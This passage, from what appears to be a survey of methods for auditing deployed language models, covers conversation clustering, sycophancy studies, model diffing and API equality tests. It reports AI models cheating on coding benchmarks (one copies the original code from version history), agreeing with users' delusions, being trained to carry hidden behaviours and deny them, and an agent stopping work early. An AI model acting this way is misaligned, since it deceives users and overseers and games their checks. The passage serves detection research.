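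Hierarchical summarisation covers one user in detail, while Clio covers many users in less detail. A click farm that spread its work over 500 accounts might look innocent in every single-user report and show up only as a cluster.

### Asking about the model instead of the user

In all of these cases, the user is doing something wrong. Misbehaviour by the model is harder to find this way because clusters tend to follow the topic. If the facet is the user's task, a thousand conversations with bad advice about divorce will land in the same cluster as those with good advice. To separate them, the analyst needs a facet that describes the model's conduct.

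Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used Clio's methods to identify the values expressed in Claude's answers. They started with 700,000 conversations, kept the 308,210 that called for judgement, and found 3,307 values in them. The most common included helpfulness and professionalism, but "dominance" and "amorality" also appeared, each at a rate of around 0.01%, or roughly 30 conversations. The researchers passed these to Anthropic's safety teams as possible misuse through jailbreaks, in which a user's prompt gets a model past its safety training.

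Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has a narrower aim, measuring how often Claude flatters people who want advice about their lives. The study used the same privacy-preserving tool, but sorted about 38,000 conversations into nine domains chosen in advance. A grader found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

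Anthropic then looked at what users did just before Claude gave in, such as criticising its first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. It built training scenarios from these patterns. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions in a deliberately difficult test. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to the new training data.

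Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups, including the AI evaluator METR, used it to run their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The main difficulty was wording the questions. A badly worded question can produce categories that misrepresent the conversations, and nobody can read the conversations to check. Anthropic's own staff refine a question over weeks. The outside groups practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations.

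### Starting from unhappy users

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for misbehaviour without choosing a type, such as sycophancy, in advance. A grader first looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. It then considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused this, and quotes the evidence. Finally, models cluster the diagnoses and summarise the common themes. Because these clusters describe faults in the model's behaviour, they are less likely to group conversations by topic.

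In one conversation, a user who had felt an earthquake asked ChatGPT where it was centred. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake from an out-of-date source and repeated the mistake when the user objected. In another, the user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, so the user lost data. A third user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do.

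The grader also found that ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, instead of taking the obvious next step. It did this for eight turns in a row, until the user told it to stop. Each offer is polite on its own, so a grader that scored one reply at a time would have no reason to flag it.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates. Doubling the rate halves the reading needed to find each violation, but most violations may still lie elsewhere. Suppose that the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and that violations are twice as common there as in the rest. These conversations would contain

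(0.10 × 2) / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 18%

of all violations. The other 82% would be in conversations that the search skips.

A user's mood can also worsen after the model behaves well. In the Anthropic Insights pilot, researchers at Oxford found that users pushed back more when Claude refused or disagreed, which is sometimes the right response. The second step of OpenAI's method, in which the grader looks for an actual fault, is meant to filter out such cases.

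As a check, OpenAI compared the faults that the grader found in three models. GPT-5's faults more often involved a cold tone than GPT-4o's, and less often involved untrue statements. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in honesty and in following instructions. These differences matched public complaints and OpenAI's internal tests, and they remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The check shows that the method can recover large, well-known differences, but provides little evidence that it can find small ones. The method also depends on a capable grader. In a separate test against expert labels, GPT-5 was better than o3 at finding real faults without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than o1.

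### Harm that users enjoy

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They measured how often the conversations had "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't reflect their values.

A small model first screened out conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. It rated 0.076% of conversations, about 1,100 in the sample, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

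With a sample this large, chance can shift the estimate by only about 0.004 percentage points. Errors by the models matter much more. The screening step missed about 10% of the relevant conversations. Over 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe). A grader that always answered "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

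The last step was to cluster the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion to show how the harm happened. This produced 132 clusters. In most, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and it rarely made things up outright. In one severe cluster, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that the user was the target of a conspiracy, with replies such as "CONFIRMED".

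The clusters also revealed an error in the grading. The grader was supposed to flag users who treated the AI as an authority, but the second most common pattern among the flagged conversations was users who made the AI call *them* master.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings. Most users who had acted on a distorted belief still held it at the end of the conversation. A search for worsening moods would miss many of these people because they were satisfied. Sharma and colleagues could find them only by defining the harm in advance. For privacy reasons, they also looked at one conversation at a time, so they could not see a belief that grew over months of chats.

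### Rare events and lost details

Clustering works best on behaviour that is common enough to fill a cluster. The cost estimate for Clio assumes about 100 conversations per cluster, or 1,000 clusters in a run of 100,000. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, that run contains ten cases. Even if all ten landed in one cluster, the other 90 conversations in it would show no misbehaviour. The naming model would read a sample of 50, including about five of the bad cases. It is instructed to choose a name that fits most of the sample, so the name would probably not mention the misbehaviour.

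Severe reality distortion, at 76 cases per 100,000 conversations, is too rare to reach the minimum cluster size. Screening conversations before clustering them solves this, but somebody then has to decide what to screen for. Removing the minimum, as Anthropic does for safety work, helps only when the bad cases are similar enough to group together. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse, and that finding no misuse doesn't prove there was none.

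Summaries lose information too. If a user asks for a login page and the model writes one with a security flaw, an accurate two-sentence summary will mention the login page but not the flaw. Clio's instructions also tell the summarising model to leave out proper nouns, to protect privacy. If a model wrote worse code for customers in Tibet, the clusters would not reveal it, because the summaries would include neither the flaw nor the word "Tibet". Paired prompts are a much better way to find this kind of problem.

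### Grouping by conduct and comparing groups

In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) try to compare the actions of agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, without the topic of the task affecting the result. They split each transcript into single actions, such as running a command. A model then describes each action in general terms, without file or project names, so two agents searching for a function in different programs get nearly the same description. Software places the descriptions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.

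The map has too many clusters to read them all, so the researchers compare groups of transcripts, such as those of different models on the same benchmark. At each point on the map they calculate

Δ = density of one group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

A high value means that one group does something much more than the others. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching the first clear case of cheating on three coding benchmarks.

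| Benchmark | Full method | Without general descriptions | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 29 |

Without the general descriptions, the method did no better on SWE-bench than reading transcripts at random, perhaps because differences between the projects hid the differences in conduct.

The cheating on SWE-bench and ImpossibleBench was already known, but the cheating on Commit0 was new. Commit0 removes code from a project and asks the agent to rewrite it. The map showed that MiniMax-M2.5 looked through the project's version history unusually often, where it found the original code and copied it. A grader can easily miss this. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the same trick on SWE-bench, Claude called the action a routine step and recognised the problem only after reading a report of the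 exploit.

The comparison misses cheating that every model does equally often, because the difference in density is then close to zero. Cheating that occurs in only one or two transcripts may not form a visible cluster either. Many of the differences that do stand out are innocent, since models can have different working habits.

### From a cluster to a test

Zhong and colleagues call their density map a visual guide and not a statistical test, and the same is true of a cluster. A cluster's size doesn't measure how often a behaviour occurs, because the boundaries depend on the number of clusters chosen (k), and one behaviour can be split across several clusters. An analyst who browses thousands of clusters will also find some that look striking by chance.

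A correction for multiple comparisons partly solves this problem. When Huang and colleagues tested which values went with which tasks, they required a deviation of 4.33 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, roughly the threshold for a Bonferroni correction with 3,300 comparisons. The analyst still has to write the pattern as instructions for a grader and count cases in new conversations.

Using clusters to instruct a grader can make it catch less cheating. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from their clusters to a grader's prompt. At a 5% false alarm rate, GPT-4.1 caught 44% of cheating transcripts, up from 36%, but the stronger GPT-5.4-mini caught only 58%, down from 86%, perhaps because it focused on the examples and missed other kinds of cheating.

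Sometimes an investigator can test the suspected cause directly. After Zhong and colleagues reported the flaw in Commit0, its maintainers removed the version history and ran the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and the model took almost four times as long to finish. The published scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, so the benchmark probably had 16 tasks, of which the model solved eight before the change and three after. Four other models lost about two tasks each, which could be due to the missing history or to ordinary variation between runs.

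## Finding what changed between model versions

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that the model had become overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to count those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

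A metaphor about a "little goblin" is harmless, and no test score had dropped. OpenAI counted uses of the word "goblin" only because a researcher had noticed it.

### Tracing the goblins to a reward

The increase did not look alarming at first. When mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, OpenAI compared the personalities that users can choose for ChatGPT. One of these, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it:

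(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the gap. It doesn't explain why mentions grew from one model to the next, so OpenAI looked at how the models were trained. Researchers compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of datasets.

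A reward with no bias towards creatures would favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked. With 21, the smallest number that gives 76.2%, an unbiased reward would favour creatures in 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. The researchers had also picked this reward because it stood out from the others, so the percentage alone could be weak evidence.

The changes during training are better evidence for the explanation. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and developers reused some of those outputs as examples for later training. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspicious numbers of mentions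 of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

Every step of this investigation started from a word someone already suspected. If a model's investment advice became slightly riskier with each version, there might be no such word to count.

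### Comparing answers to the same prompts

A formal test of equality can show that two versions differ, but not how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find the differences without suspecting any in advance. They give both versions the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, and a model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software clusters these differences, and another model turns each cluster into a hypothesis, such as "version A uses more tables".

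A grader then checks each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. The researchers calculate two numbers from its verdicts:

- Frequency: the share of prompts on which one version shows the behaviour more than the other.
- Accuracy: the share of those prompts on which it is the predicted version.

A preview of a newer release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed from the stable release in ways that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with formatted equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

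Reporting frequency and accuracy separately matters for harmful behaviour, which may be rare but consistent. Kempf and colleagues also tested a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. The grader found a difference on 17 of the 500 prompts, and the fine-tuned model was more harmful each time. If the models were equally harmful, all 17 differences would go in the same direction in about one in 65,000 tests. An analyst who ranked hypotheses by frequency alone could still overlook the harmful advice among more frequent changes in style.

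*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical test for each hypothesis. The researchers sort the prompts by topic and split each topic in two. One model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first half and proposes a difference. Another model reads answers from the second half, without knowing which version wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description. The researchers then test whether one version's scores tend to be higher, and use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate to 5%.

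The method was tested on a Gemini model with a secret instruction to adopt a persona. The test used 36 personas, with four runs for each, and looked only at topics that the persona wasn't about. In every run, at least one topic produced a correct description of the persona, and on average 65% of topics did. But the personas changed the model's answers on almost every topic, so this is weak evidence that the method would find a subtle change.

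A comparison on fixed prompts can also find only the behaviours that those prompts elicit. Kempf and colleagues tested a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman, and their comparison did not detect the assumption. Few of the WildChat prompts gave the model a chance to show it, and even on those it appeared rarely and inconsistently.

### Agents that write their own prompts

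Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* tries to solve this problem by letting an AI agent choose the prompts. The agent starts from a simple request, such as one for a haiku about a rainy Monday, and has at most 10 turns to explore. In each turn it can send new prompts to both models and collect up to five answers per prompt from each. It sees the models' answers but not their reasoning. The agent is instructed to assume the models are identical, to try to disprove any difference it suspects, and to report nothing if the evidence is poor.

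The researchers ran the agent 50 times, each time from a different starting request, and got nearly 50 findings. They applied it to several pairs of Gemini models, had another model pick the three most interesting findings for each pair, and report that the differences held up to spot checks. For example:

- When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused requests about weapons or severe violence, it often added suicide helpline numbers that nobody had asked for. Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user had mentioned self-harm.
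- When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the names and the genders.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite always refused.

The agent is suited to differences as stark as these. With five answers from each model, a behaviour that appears in four of one model's answers and none of the other's is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.048). If it also appears in one of the other model's answers, the p-value rises to 0.21. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers will usually not appear in five. The agent can collect more evidence over several turns, but it could not establish that a flaw rate had risen from 20% to 28%.

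To check for false positives, the researchers gave the agent two identical models. It sometimes reported a difference, at a rate they describe as generally low. They expect to lower the rate further by having one agent propose hypotheses and another test them.

They also planted differences by giving one copy of a model a secret instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as answering in French if the prompt was under 30 words long. The agent earned half the marks for identifying the behaviour and half for the condition. In one run it reported that the model answered in French when prompts were under about 175 characters, which earned full marks.

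The agent was much better at finding the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. This is a serious weakness if a model misbehaves only for certain customers, because the condition then identifies who is affected. The agent also struggled when its starting requests never met the condition. In one such case, the model switched to British English only if the prompt contained spelling errors. The agent missed this and instead reported a difference in how the two copies answered the question "Are you Gemini?"

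Comparing two models worked better than auditing one. The researchers planted subtler changes, such as making answers 10% longer or switching the indentation of Python code between two and four spaces. An agent that could compare both models almost always scored higher than a nearly identical agent with access only to the changed one. Two-space indentation is normal, so an agent needs a second model to detect the change. When the model changed its indentation only for prompts that mentioned an animal, the single-model agent reported that the model named all its fictional dogs and cats Barnaby. The comparing agent noticed the indentation change but not its link to animals.

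The agents also missed that one Gemma model assumed its user was a woman. They reported instead that it wrote shorter answers with less formatting and fewer disclaimers about being an AI. These differences seemed to be real but were side effects of the training. Google DeepMind argues that the problem was the model, because its training had changed so much else. One commenter suggested building such a model with fewer side effects by fine-tuning it on its own answers to a prompt that describes the user as female.

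That argument is reasonable for scoring the agents fairly, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use them, because a real update also changes many things at once. The agent is instructed to stop once it has confirmed one difference, so most of the 50 runs can end after finding only the most obvious differences.

### Controlling false discoveries

An agent that invents its own hypotheses also faces the problem of multiple comparisons. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use models to search for patterns in another model's behaviour without statistical safeguards. Depending on the method, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Google DeepMind used different agents to compare models, but the result is a good reason to distrust any list of findings that the searcher hasn't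 tested on new outputs.

One remedy is to spend half of the outputs on the search and the other half on testing what it found. Madras and colleagues convert each p-value from the second half into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the winnings from a fair bet of $1 against the null hypothesis, so a large one means that the null hypothesis predicted badly. The conversion is

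E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where the investigator chooses κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50.

If the search may propose up to K hypotheses and investigators tolerate a share α of false discoveries, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th highest e-value is at least K / (α × k), and accepts the top k hypotheses. With K = 20 and α = 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of 200, or a p-value of about 6 in a million, whereas the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would accept a p-value of 0.005. The e-value procedure is stricter, but its guarantee holds however the hypotheses are related, and investigators can multiply e-values from successive rounds of evidence.

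Madras and colleagues used a somewhat less strict version, which brought false discoveries down to about the 10% target but also lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. Some of that loss comes from having to set K before the search begins. An investigator who allows for 100 hypotheses but tests only 20 has to meet a threshold five times higher than necessary.

The paper's own method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses tested. To keep the guarantee valid, DISCO shows the searching agent only which broad band each e-value falls in when the agent chooses what to test next, and requires it to stop testing a hypothesis once the evidence passes a preset limit. DISCO made more true discoveries than the comparable methods while keeping false ones within the target.

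### Ranking outputs by likelihood

If an investigator can see token probabilities as well as text, they can use them to decide which outputs to read first. The method needs a trusted reference model, usually the version from before the suspect training. The suspect model writes many outputs, and the investigator calculates how surprising each one is to both models. The usual measure is perplexity:

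perplexity = exp( −average of ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. If the suspect model typically gave each token of a passage a probability of 0.5 and the reference gave it 0.1, their perplexities are 2 and 10. For an ordinary passage, both might be close to 2. The investigator ranks the passages with the largest gaps first, because these contain what the suspect model has learned to write and the reference has not.

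*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test such tools. It uses 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model. The best tool tested, which uses a helper model to write many passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

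An investigator given the outputs with the largest perplexity gaps had an average success rate of 73%. The method found nearly all the behaviours in models that had learned them from documents describing the behaviour. But this may be because those models leak their training data, which the highest-ranked outputs sometimes repeat word for word. In a separate check of 18,584 completions from smaller AuditBench models, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI model or company that appears in the training documents. The method could do much worse on a model that developed a bad behaviour during ordinary training, because its training data may not include a description of that behaviour.

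Other methods use the same probabilities differently. *Diff Mining* runs both models on ordinary text and looks for tokens that fine-tuning has made more or less likely. It identified more than a third of the biases researchers had planted. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds that a reference model prompted to be safe can replace the original model if the original isn't available.

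An investigator can also exaggerate the difference. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 report from a company that studies the inner workings of models, generates text with modified probabilities. For each possible token,

p_amplified ∝ p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

where "before" and "after" refer to the training under investigation, and α sets the strength. If training made a token ten times likelier, α = 0.3 doubles its weight again. The effect builds up over a whole answer because every token gets the same treatment.

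Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With α = 0.3, the rate was 1 in 30. The second rate doesn't measure how often users would see such answers, so the investigator still has to estimate that from ordinary outputs.

Some hidden behaviours leave too little trace in outputs for any comparison to detect. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) could not tell pairs of models apart using ten kinds of attack. They separated them only by lightly fine-tuning both models in each pair on examples of the behaviour. The model that already had the behaviour learned it faster.

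### What caused the Claude Code decline

Users of an AI product see the combined effect of the model's weights, the servers that run it, its settings, its system prompt and the surrounding software. A change in any of these can make the model seem worse.

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo posted a complaint about Anthropic's coding agent on the software site GitHub, titled *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* identifies Laurenzo as an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives a fuller version of the analysis, covering 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Claude wrote this version from the user's logs.

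The analysis found that the agent read 6.6 files for every edit before 13 February and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files that it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Those percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the second, so chance is a very poor explanation for the rise.

A change in the work is a better explanation. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. By early March, the user was running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The same model might need to read different amounts on different projects.

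Another of the figures is much weaker. The user wrote a script to catch phrases the agent used to avoid work, such as "good stopping point". TechRadar repeated the finding that these went from zero to about 10 a day after 8 March. But the user had added each phrase to the script after the agent tried to stop too early, so the script would naturally find more matches in the period when those incidents happened. The count also doesn't adjust for the extra sessions.

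On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that quality had suffered and named three causes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default reasoning effort was medium instead of high.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive.
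- From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in a final answer.

All three changes were to the product, and Anthropic said that the API, through which developers use the model directly, was unaffected. Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The bug would have affected some people far more than others. For example, the programmer Willison (2026) estimates in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he spends more time in sessions resumed after a long break than in new ones.

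InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that Anthropic did not verify every claim in the user's analysis, but that the symptoms closely match the three causes. The dates match less closely. The table lists the user's weekly figures alongside the changes that Anthropic and its staff have described. The first row covers only three days.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change to Claude Code |
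|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug starts deleting reasoning |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the decline came before 4 March, when the first of Anthropic's three changes took effect. The third came after the logs ended. Anthropic's account therefore explains at most the later part of the decline and doesn't confirm the part that began in February.

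One possible cause of the February change is adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long to reason. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, named it as one of two changes that would have affected the depth of reasoning. It arrived with a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, so sessions from before that release must have used an earlier model. The switch to new weights could explain some of the February change, though it played no part in the three problems that Anthropic fixed.

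In a later post, Cherny described five transcripts from another user who had set the effort to high. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and said the team was investigating. Anthropic's account of the three causes does not mention this.

Two other claims in the user's analysis lack confirmation. The first linked the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from the logs in early March. Cherny replied that this changed only the display. The second was that the model reasoned less when Anthropic's servers were busy. In the simplest version of this claim, reasoning would be shorter during working hours, but the analysis estimated that after 8 March it was 18% shorter outside them. The analysis then pointed to individual hours that seemed to fit, but with 24 hours to choose from,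 some will fit by chance. The highest estimate, for 1 a.m., was based on 13 samples.

Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems, and it had tested the new system prompt for weeks without seeing any harm. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means the share of tasks solved fell from 70% to 67%, detecting the drop with 80% power would take about 3,800 tasks per version by the two-proportion formula. If both versions attempted the same tasks and got different results on 10% of them, about 860 tasks would be enough.

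Attribution is even harder for outsiders, who must first rule out random variation. Kaplan cites a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Kaplan describes a test of ChatGPT-5 that was repeated two months later through the same API name, by which time the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

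A difference measured through the API may not come from the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse, and the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) points out that comparing two hosted versions tests the weights and the serving software together. Separating them requires open-weight models that the investigator can keep fixed.

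A Claude Code user could still have narrowed down the cause by saving a set of tasks in January and running them every week, both in Claude Code and through the API with fixed settings. If only the Claude Code results got worse, the likely cause would be the product. If both got worse, the cause could be the weights or the servers, and only Anthropic could tell which.

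## Testing whether two models produce the same distribution

Anyone who uses a model only through an API can see its answers but can't inspect the model itself. The provider can replace it with a cheaper version under the same name, such as a quantized one, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. An investigator can first test whether anything has changed, then try to identify the change.

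Checking whether two models produce the same distribution is what statisticians call a two-sample problem. The investigator collects a set of outputs from a reference model and a set from the model behind the API, then tests the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. The reference can be published weights that the investigator runs, or the same API at an earlier date.

Two models can get the same benchmark score while giving different answers, so equal scores don't show that they produce the same distribution. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare the answers directly, and most later methods build on their formulation of the problem.

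### Maximum mean discrepancy

Their test starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the similarity within each model's answers with the similarity between the two models:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two from the API, k is the kernel, and E means the average. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two API answers agree at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer agree at 11. The MMD is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If the models were identical, all three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero.

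The MMD's name comes from another definition. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) describes the MMD as the largest gap between a function's average values under two distributions, across all functions in a certain class. Gao and colleagues use the square of that gap.

Even when two models are identical, the MMD between limited samples of their outputs is rarely exactly zero. To find out how large the MMD gets by chance, the researchers draw both samples from the reference model, calculate the MMD, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the MMD between the two models being compared. An investigator who can't collect more reference outputs can reshuffle outputs between the two original samples instead, as Rauba and colleagues did, though this may reduce the test's power.

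The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can find. With some kernels, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. One of these kernels counts two answers as similar only if they match exactly. Long answers almost never do, so a test using this kernel has little power on small samples.

Counting matching positions works much better in small samples, but it measures only how often each token appears at each position, so it misses differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose a user asks whether a file is safe and what to do with it. One model answers "safe, open" half the time and "unsafe, delete" the other half. Another answers "safe, delete" half the time and "unsafe, open" the other half. Each word appears at each position equally often in both models' answers, so the MMD is zero, even though the second model always gives the wrong advice for its verdict.

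Gao and colleagues tested the method on five open-weight models. They had the models continue 25 Wikipedia passages and compared each original model with quantized versions and with watermarked versions, whose word choices carry a hidden statistical mark. With 10 continuations per passage, or 250 per model, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much less able to distinguish 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, a difference most users would consider harmless.

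The test also detected changes outside the domain of the fine-tuning data. When a version of Llama 3 8B had been fine-tuned for one pass on 1,000 examples of code, the test detected a difference from the original on the Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

### An audit of Llama providers

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. The researchers accepted a model with either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as a faithful copy, and flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both versions. Each audit cost less than $1.

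They flagged 11 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.

Some differences were large. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The researchers print three of its continuations of a passage about a book of film interviews. All three give the same publisher and year, while the reference model's continuations vary. The researchers suggest that Perplexity's outputs were less random than the original's. A lower temperature setting could cause this without a change to the weights.

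A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On programming problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

### Checking answers against the reference weights

Providers may also try to cheat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a provider could recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model, or mix genuine answers with substitutes at random. Mixing is very effective against the MMD. If a share s of the answers comes from the substitute, the MMD shrinks to s times its full value, and the squared MMD to s² times. A provider that substitutes 10% of answers therefore reduces the squared MMD to 1% of its full value.

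In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to make the test traffic look ordinary by sending the API 100 prompts from real users, once each, whereas Gao and colleagues repeat every prompt about ten times. But the investigator must have the reference weights and generate 100 answers to each prompt locally.

Each answer then gets a score for how unexpected its words are. At every position, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer actually used. For each prompt, the researchers calculate where the API's answer falls among the reference answers:

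r = (reference answers with a lower score + U × reference answers with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API serves the reference model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the API's answers are consistently more surprising, the values of r cluster near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the 100 values are from an even spread.

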